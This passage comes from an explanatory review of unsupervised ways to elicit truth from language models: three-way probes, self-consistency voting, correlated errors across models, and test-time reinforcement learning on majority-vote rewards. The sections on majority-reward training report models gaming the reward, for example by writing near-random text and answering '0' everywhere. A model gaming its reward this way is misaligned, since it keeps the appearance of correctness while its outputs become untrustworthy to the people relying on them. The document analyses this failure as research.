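Their own probe, sAwMIL, learns from labelled statements, so it isn't an unsupervised method. Its value here is as evidence about what the activations contain. It works like this:

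1. For each statement, it takes the activations of every token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia", but the probe doesn't assume that the signal sits at the very end.
2. It finds a direction along which at least some tokens from true statements stand out from the tokens of all other statements.
3. It marks the tokens that stand out most as carrying the signal, provided that they belong to the part of the statement that settles its truth, and trains an ordinary linear classifier on them.
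4. It does the same for false statements and for "neither" statements, then converts the three scores into three probabilities.

A final step uses further labelled statements to work out how confident the probe must be before it answers. The probe abstains if more than one label remains plausible or if none does.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built three datasets of about 7,000 to 8,500 statements each, covering the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names from letter patterns in real ones, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist.

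Two-way probes handled these statements badly. On Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, a probe trained only on true and false statements labeled 79% of the statements about invented cities as true. On an earlier model, Gemma-7B, the same kind of probe labeled 79% of them as false. Half of the statements were negated, so each probe must often have given a statement and its negation the same label. Asking the models directly wasn't much better, even with "neither" among the options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled 94% of the statements about invented words as false.

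The three-way probe did much better. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged between 0.79 and 0.96 on new statements from the dataset it was trained on, and between 0.62 and 0.90 on the other two datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third kind of signal for statements they can't classify as true or false.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to two-way probes, which never saw a "neither" statement in training. All three datasets also use invented names for the "neither" category, so the probe's third signal may reflect unfamiliar names rather than a lack of support for a claim. An unfamiliar name is a good reason to withhold judgement, but detecting one wouldn't help with a disputed political claim or an open question about familiar things. The researchers say the invented statements need checking against more natural examples.

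They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't opposites. The *effective rank* of the pair, which is 1 if both lie on a single line and 2 if they are fully independent, averaged 1.93. Some of this independence probably comes from the design, because the "true" probe has to separate true statements from "neither" statements as well as from false ones, which can tilt its direction away from the line between true and false. The result is therefore better evidence for a third group than for a difference in how models treat truth and falsehood.

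In a further test, the researchers shifted a model's activations along the three-way probe's "true" direction just before the last part of a statement. In 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, this affected the probability of the correct ending significantly more than, or differently from, the probability of a random ending. Shifting along the two-way probe's direction did so in 24. The three-way probe's direction therefore seems to affect what the models output, at least for simple facts.

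Adding a third label, "neither", to an unsupervised method would be hard. Without a penalty for using that label, the method could apply it to every statement and never contradict itself. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid this problem by supplying labelled examples of all three kinds. A method without labelled examples needs another way to set how often it withholds judgement, and coherence alone doesn't provide one.

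### Why nobody would notice

The researchers could see that the methods had sorted LIAR by political leaning because they had labels for both truth and political leaning. Someone using the same methods on questions that nobody can check would see only confident, orderly answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a company looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't spot. If the method had found some pattern other than lawbreaking, the company might learn of it only after serious harm.

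Without an answer key, the remaining checks are weak. Looking for contradictions would catch a probe that calls both a statement and its negation true, but it would miss mistakes that are consistent with each other. People make such mistakes too. In the author-gender task from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the human annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but only 54% of their labels on the training examples were correct.

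Comparing several methods doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Prompting and probing work quite differently, but on LIAR both followed political leaning, so their agreement would have looked like evidence that they had found the truth. Testing a method first on school mathematics can also mislead, because truth is unusually prominent there and a good score may not carry over to other tasks. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on datasets with the same difficulties as the intended use. That would catch the difficulties researchers have thought of, but a real task could contain a prominent pattern they didn't expect.

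## Self-consistency voting: taking the most frequent answer

Self-consistency voting is simpler than CCS and ICM, which check whether the labels of different statements fit together. It samples many answers to the same question from a model and keeps the most frequent one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for problems that take several steps of reasoning. It needs no labels or training, only more computing time.

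### Forty chains of reasoning

Language models do better on such problems when they write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The usual practice in 2022 was to have the model write one chain, taking the most probable token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead had it pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that it wrote 40 different chains. They then threw the reasoning away and counted the final answers. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, the method returns

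$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which is just the answer $a$ with the most votes among $m$ chains.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The model has to work out how far apart the stops are. Its most probable chain gave 40 miles. Among the sampled chains, one subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got the correct answer, 25.

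The gains were large for the time. These are the results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters:

| Questions | One chain | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-no, several steps) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| BoolQ (yes-no) | 74.2% | 78.4% |

PaLM is long out of date, and newer models get most of GSM8K right in one attempt, but the method is still widely used. Weighting chains by the probability the model assigned them didn't help (74.1% on GSM8K). The vote also doesn't take into account whether the reasoning is sound. In another of the examples, a chain had slightly wrong population figures for two cities called Albany but still reached the right answer, so it counted as much as a chain with no errors.

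### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a modern statement. An odd number of voters choose between two options. If they vote independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. When each of $n$ voters is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

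$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, either all three are right ($0.6^3 = 0.216$) or exactly two are ($3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$), which makes 64.8%. Larger groups do better, provided that $p$ is above one half:

| Votes | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
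| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows the bat example, in which a single answer is right 40% of the time but the most frequent of 101 answers is right only 2% of the time.

### One witness, asked many times

The samples are independent in the narrow sense that the model draws each answer separately, so a lack of independence in this sense does not explain the bat result. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five runs of 256 samples per problem and found that the correlation between samples was only about 0.0007 after allowing for each problem's difficulty.

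The samples are not independent evidence about the facts, because they all come from one set of probabilities, which the model learned from one body of text. Sampling again is like asking the same witness the same question many times, which shows precisely what the witness tends to say but adds nothing about what happened. Bay and Yearick prove that the vote converges to the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows, which follows from the law of large numbers. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of questions on which that answer is correct, and more sampling cannot raise that share.

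An average accuracy above 50% isn't enough to satisfy Condorcet's condition, either. Suppose a model answers yes-no questions and is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%. With enough votes, it gets all the easier questions right and all the others wrong, so voting lowers its accuracy to 50%.

Bahuguna found in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) that, on a benchmark of hard science questions, a vote of 64 samples did worse than a single sample on 56.6% of the problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Voting can hurt on most questions and still raise average accuracy, because the gain on one question can be much larger than the loss on another. Where the right answer has a 5% chance, voting can lower accuracy by at most 5 points, but where the right answer is the most likely one at 40%, voting can raise it by up to 60.

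### When wrong answers scatter

Self-consistency voting fits a consensus theory of truth, with samples from a single model taking the place of Rorty's "peers". A unanimous answer gets a perfect score whether or not it is true.

The best defence of the method is Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to end in the same answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to end in answers that differ from one another. The right answer could then win without a majority. Suppose a model gets a sum right 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the most frequent answer will almost certainly be right, even though about 70% of the attempts are wrong.

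Bay and Yearick's data show that this really happens. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters was right in about 27% of single attempts, and voting raised this to 45%. It gave the correct answer more than half the time on just 20% of the problems. So more than half of the vote's successes were on problems that the model usually got wrong. (At least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems, but without an answer key nobody can tell which one.)

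Mistakes can only scatter if there are enough wrong answers to scatter over. A yes-no question has one. For other kinds of question, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the scatter directly. If $n$ of the samples for a problem are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples match is

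$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With four wrong samples, three of them identical, $C = (3 \times 2)/(4 \times 3) = 0.5$. Althoubi used two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same parameters:

| Benchmark | Form of answer | Matching errors, reasoning off | Matching errors, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Open | 10–14% | 19–26% |
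| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Open | 30–38% | 49–51% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Four options | 61–65% | 74–77% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | Ten options | 59–60% | 75–77% |

If errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers would match 33% of the time on GPQA-Diamond and 11% on MMLU-Pro. The defence therefore works fairly well for mathematics problems with open answers and badly for multiple choice, where one wrong option is often much more attractive than the others. Some of the agreement on multiple choice also comes from the order of the options rather than their content. Althoubi cites work by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%.

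Reasoning made errors match more often in all ten comparisons, which is a problem for a method designed for reasoning. But it also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A larger majority tends to be more reliable. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the vote was more accurate when more of the samples agreed. This makes the most frequent answer attractive as a training reward too, but agreement can't expose errors that a model makes every time. Althoubi reports that when Tan and colleagues looked at errors that were identical in all fifteen samples, a detector based on disagreement did slightly worse than chance at telling them from correct answers. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting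 method, model and benchmark was significantly better than plain counting.

### Votes across different models

Polling different models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem will persist as models improve.

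The questions may explain part of this, since those that strong models still miss may have an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of benchmarks, and allowed for tempting options by estimating from other models how attractive each question's wrong answers were. It measured the similarity of two models by how much better their outputs compressed together than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess over chance but didn't remove it.

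A standard formula from survey research converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If $n$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than nine independent judges would have achieved.

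However, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority of correlated voters still converges to the truth, only more slowly, if their shared influences never make them more likely to be wrong than right. The majority fails on questions where a shared influence makes most voters more likely to be wrong. The saying "blind as a bat" could be such an influence, and a thousand models trained on it would do no better than one.

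Voting across models has had mixed results. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used the agreement of models from other families to choose among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers. This beat self-consistency voting by 8.3 points on olympiad problems, but by only 2.6 on GPQA and 2.8 on MMLU-Pro. The smaller gains on these two multiple-choice benchmarks are consistent with errors scattering less there. But the method may have done better simply because some of the other models were stronger than DeepSeek-V3.2. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that another model's answers can improve on a weaker model's vote, but did not establish that this is better than using the more accurate model alone.

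*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options and all 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

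Identifying the best model requires labels, and so does learning how to combine several models. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used about 3,200 questions with known answers to train a system that chooses among the responses of three small models. The system scored 4.6 points higher than the best of the three, while a plain majority vote scored 3.5 points lower.

### Crowds that forecast

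Forecasting is a natural version of the changed-fact question, because a model's training data can't contain the outcome of a later event. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. On the 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended, the models' average forecast was on the right side of 50% only 51.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 53.2% of the time.

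Douven also scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313. A weighted combination, fitted to 160 questions with known outcomes, scored 0.241, which beat every individual model but was only just better than forecasting 50%. The weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so the combined forecast moved away from their forecasts. The models' forecasts therefore contained some useful information, but weighting them equally didn't extract it, and finding better weights required known outcomes.

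Individual models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions settled before their training data ended, which suggests that much of their apparent forecasting skill came from memory. The human market did about twice as well as the models' average, even when Douven used the market's prices from the date the newest model's training data ended. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues had found a crowd of 12 models statistically indistinguishable from 925 human forecasters. Douven's explanation is that those forecasters guessed separately, whereas traders react to one another and to news.

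### Crowds that talk

Discussion can also make a group of models worse. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) grouped 12 copies of a model and assigned each a starting level of confidence in a claim. Over eight rounds, each copy saw another's confidence and stated its own again. The false claims included the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, then used their measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000.

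For four of the eight models, groups of copies drifted towards confident belief in false claims. In the real groups, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with an average confidence of 73% in the false claims, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with 79%. The two smallest models became more confident in true and false claims by about the same amount, so they were just agreeing with whatever they were asked about. Groups of the other four models came to reject the false claims. The outcome depended heavily on the choice of model and little on which copies could see which others.

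The models were small and exchanged confidence levels rather than reasons, so the experiment differs greatly from the discussion Habermas had in mind. But it does show that agreement reached by exchanging views can be less reliable than a vote taken beforehand, because each participant's small bias adds up over the rounds. Some methods avoid the incentive to agree by using rewards that don't simply favour agreement.

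### Unanimous answers that change under pressure

Misleading context may easily change even a unanimous, correct answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less with milder versions, and a single agent who gave the right answer helped considerably. The result shows that 30 identical answers are little evidence of how firmly a model holds to them, though changing one's mind when everyone else disagrees isn't always unreasonable.

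Xu and colleagues propose also asking about related facts, on average about eight per question. For someone's term in office, these might cover the rest of that person's career. Their *neighbour-consistency* score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its $m$ neighbours:

$$S = \hat{p}(\text{main answer correct}) \times \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(\text{neighbour } i \text{ correct})^{1/m}$$

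If the model always gets the main question right, and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is $1 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

The researchers took questions with unanimous correct answers and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents pressured the models, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on the high-scoring questions and by 23 to 29 points on the low-scoring ones, depending on the model. So knowing the surrounding facts seems to make a correct answer more stable.

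It is less clear that this could help anyone find the truth. Every question in the comparison started with a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the score would expose a unanimous mistake. A model might be just as steady about bats being blind if it also believed that they navigate by sound *because* they can't see. And despite its name, the score measures whether the neighbouring answers are correct, which requires an answer key. Without one, a researcher could check only whether the answers fit together, and would again be relying on coherence.

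## Training on the majority answer

Self-consistency voting leaves the model unchanged, but test-time reinforcement learning uses the same vote to train it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed this method for questions that come without answers, including those the model is about to be tested on.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: the model produces an output, a program gives it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the model's answer with an answer key. Zuo and colleagues replaced the key with a vote. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most frequent final answer $\hat{a}$ becomes a *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although the model itself produced it. A solution that ends in answer $a_i$ then gets the reward

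$$r_i = \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat{a})$$

which is 1 if it matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The updated model then writes new solutions, which lead to a new vote.

### Two updates on the bat question

Suppose the model answers "Are bats blind?" five times, with three answers of "yes" and two of "no", so the majority answer is "yes". The average reward is 0.6, so the reward for each "yes" is 0.4 above average and the reward for each "no" is 0.6 below. How far the probabilities move depends on the training settings. Assume for simplicity that each update doubles the odds of the winning answer. The odds of "yes" against "no" then go from 3:2 to 6:2, and to 12:2 if "yes" wins again.

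| | "Yes" (false) | "No" (true) | Chance that a vote of five returns "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| After one update | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| After two updates | 86% | 14% | 2% |

The updates make the false answer more common and later votes less likely to reward the true one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

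### Early gains

On mathematics, the method nevertheless worked very well at first. These are Zuo and colleagues' accuracies for single attempts, before and after training on each benchmark's own questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
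| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

AMC, AIME and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems. The gains were much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice benchmark of the four. This fits Althoubi's finding that wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions.

The trained models also did better than the majority votes they were trained on. On AMC, a small Qwen model's single attempts after training scored more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote over 16 attempts. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the vote during training, since an improved model also produces better pseudo-labels.

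Some of the improvement may have little to do with truth. Before training, the small Qwen model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and wrote an average of 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% and wrote an average of 624 tokens. It may partly have learned to finish its solutions and state an answer. Random labels helped the models in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments in a similar way, by showing them the form of the task.

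Zuo and colleagues also explain how a false pseudo-label can give mostly correct rewards. Suppose ten solutions to a problem include two with the same wrong answer, one with the right answer, and seven with other wrong answers. The vote returns the wrong answer, but the seven others still correctly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

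The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model is right about 13% of the time, a program that gave every solution a reward of 0 would be about 87% accurate and teach the model nothing. The argument also fails for yes-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. If the majority wrongly answers "yes" to the bat question, every "yes" gets a reward of 1 and every "no" gets 0, so all the rewards are wrong.

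### Agreement without accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on larger sets of problems. They rewarded one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer and another for matching the correct answer, then tested both on other problems. With two of the three training sets, the best results from majority rewards matched those from correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 hard problems, the copy trained on majority answers improved at a similar rate for 400 to 600 steps before its accuracy collapsed, while the copy trained on correct answers kept improving.

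The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered "0". Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered "0". Both solutions got the full reward, because all the other attempts had ended in "0" too.

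Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reported a similar collapse on AIME 2025. As they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of its answers that matched the majority vote rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell from an already low 0.8% to zero. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

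Across five models and six benchmarks, training on plain majority votes raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in four. In the other three, training collapsed. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Even without a collapse, agreement can rise faster than accuracy. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Agreement among its answers grew much faster when the model was rewarded for matching the majority answer than when it was rewarded for matching the correct one. But with majority rewards, accuracy levelled off at around step 125 and ended at 22%, compared with 63% with correct-answer rewards. That gap overstates the disadvantage of majority rewards, because a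 model trained on the answers to its own test can memorise them.

These results undermine the main argument for trusting a majority vote. The argument is that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes scatter, so agreement is evidence of good reasoning. But after training on agreement, the model's answers may match only because training rewarded matching, and 32 identical answers don't show which cause produced them.

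Rewarding a model for matching the majority answer makes agreement weaker evidence of truth. Agreement among witnesses would likewise be much weaker evidence if the court paid everyone whose story matched the majority's, though some of them might still be telling the truth. Habermas's consensus theory excludes this kind of agreement because it counts only agreement reached without pressure, and a reward for matching the majority is a form of pressure. A theory that equates truth with any actual agreement would imply that a model answering "0" to every question is always right, because its answers all agree.

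### False majorities and early luck

Taking more samples seems an obvious remedy, but it fixes only one of two problems. Wang and colleagues distinguish a model that favours a false answer from a model that favours the true answer but happens to give a sample in which a false one wins. For a yes-no question that the model answers correctly with probability $\rho$, the probability that a vote of $m$ samples differs from the model's favoured answer is at most

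$$e^{-2m\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, and larger samples did make training steadier in their experiments. But if the model favours a false answer, as in the bat example, the true answer is rewarded only when sampling noise gives it the majority, which happens less often with larger samples. Wang and colleagues conclude that no one can generally detect a false majority without outside supervision, because a large false majority looks just like a large true one.

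Early luck can also decide which answer wins. If the first five-answer vote on the bat question returned "no", doubling the odds of "no" would put it ahead by 4 to 3. Across all possible sequences of votes, this simplified model settles on "no" about 24% of the time.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) works out such probabilities for real training. Three small models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter from ten options. The researchers counted a question as settled once one letter reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 settled questions, and the answer did not change on any of them.

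In the simplest version of their theory, the outcome depends on a race between the two answers that are most likely at the start:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, $\zeta_0$ is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, $\eta$ is the size of the updates and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the total noise from the votes. If the two answers start equally likely, each wins half the time. A larger initial lead or smaller updates make the leader more likely to win.

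This version predicted real outcomes badly. All the answers depend on the same parameters, so making one letter less likely can also make others less likely, and not always by the same amount. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in a simulation. The simulation's forecasts, also fixed before training, were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

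The forecasts predict which answer will win, not whether it is true. They could still show where a few correct labels would help most. In one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. The work covers only single-letter answers without written reasoning, but it does show that questions affect one another. The initial leader won 68% of the time after training on 64 questions together, compared with 83% after training on each question separately.

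### Why false labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that this influence between questions explains why majority rewards often work. For each question, training calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. It then adds up the gradients for a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiments, and changes the parameters once. For the models they measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the answers to that question. A false label on the bat question therefore has little effect on the model's answers to it. False labels matter mainly if many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

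The correct gradients do share a direction, presumably because similar reasoning helps with many problems, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions once the batch is large. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root. Let $B$ be the number of questions, $\varepsilon$ the share with a false majority, and $\rho_g$ and $\rho_e$ the average alignment between pairs of correct gradients and pairs of errors. If errors and correct gradients are about the same size, the sideways push from the false labels, relative to the correct update, is

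$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}}$$

For example, suppose that 40% of the majorities are false and $\rho_g = 0.02$:

| Questions in the batch | $R$ if the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | $R$ if the errors share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

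The measurements support the unrelated case. In Qwen3-4B, the average alignment between correct gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average alignment between the gradients of errors was at most 0.0004, about what a random reward would produce. Across five models, the expected update from majority rewards pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, and the researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

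Wilson and colleagues then reversed some of the correct rewards. Reversing up to 30% at random didn't change the direction of the update. They also reversed rewards by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as the correct update and 0 means unrelated, reversing 20% by this rule gave 0.29. Reversing 31% gave −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

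Training can also correct false majorities on problems it never used. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the model had a false majority on 66 before training. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it had a correct majority on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. An account based on each question separately can't explain this.

The two kinds of training still produce different results. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with majority rewards and by 26 points with rewards based on correct answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers had risen by only 3 points with majority rewards, compared with 10 points with correct-answer rewards. Majority training mostly made the model give its most common answer more often. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than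 unrelated errors would.

These training runs used a single model from the Qwen family, whose members can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The runs were also far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse, so the two sets of results are compatible. Under the theory, longer training might fail because errors no longer cancel once votes begin to reward answering "0", which is the same mistake on every question.

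Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to do worst where many questions share an error, as with common misconceptions. This is reasonable, though they didn't test it. The beliefs that bats are blind and that goldfish forget everything are separate mistakes, but rewarding both could teach a model to repeat popular sayings. An unsupervised method is needed most on such questions, where there is also the least reason to expect errors to cancel.

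### Repairs that still use the vote

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay collapse. The first is to stop training early, which works but requires some known correct answers to tell when accuracy peaks. The second is to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities. This requires no correct answers, and it kept accuracy from collapsing through three passes over the data. The third is to take all the votes from the original model and keep those labels fixed, which removes the incentive to answer "0" everywhere. Fixed labels did about as well as repeated voting in their experiments, but Wilson and colleagues found that they gave a much weaker push toward correct answers. Fixing the labels also keeps any wrong majority answers from the original model.

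Other repairs change how the votes are used. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole spread of answers instead of only the most common one. Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is close, but their method still collapsed on AIME 2025 with two models. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions whose answers have become too uniform, and also weight votes by the model's own confidence. Together, these changes raised their Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to only 23.5%. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often the model gives an answer. They can make a vote less noisy, but they provide no independent evidence that the winning answer is true.

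### Checking answers with a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such evidence. A second language model turns each solution's calculations into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes (five in the paper's best setting). Otherwise it counts as one.

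In the earlier problem about Henry's bike trip, the correct distance between the stops is 25 miles. Suppose five solutions give 40 miles and three give 25. A plain vote rewards 40. If the program confirms one of the three correct solutions, that solution counts as five votes, so 25 wins with $5 + 1 + 1 = 7$ votes.

This method beat plain majority training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a few points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a small Qwen model went from 15.8% to 20.8%. Accuracy still reached 18.3%, half of that gain, when the second model judged solutions without running programs. The second model's checks were right only about 73% of the time, and using a weaker model for the checks made training less stable than plain voting did. Giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than counting only those solutions.

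The clearest result came from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on the majority answer alone lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked whether each proposed solution fitted the puzzle's statements, training raised accuracy to 78.5%.

The solver's result doesn't depend on how many times the model gave an answer, so a common mistake can lose to a rare correct answer. In this respect, the method replaces consensus with an outside check. But the tool has to affect the rewards. When Liao and colleagues let the model use Python while solving problems but kept the plain vote, accuracy fell.

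A program can only check what someone has translated into code. If a solution misreads Henry's trip and subtracts 20 from 60, a program that repeats the calculation will confirm the wrong answer of 40. The bat question involves no calculation, so checking it would require another source, such as a zoological database or an observation of bats.

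## Peer prediction: rewarding answers that help predict other answers

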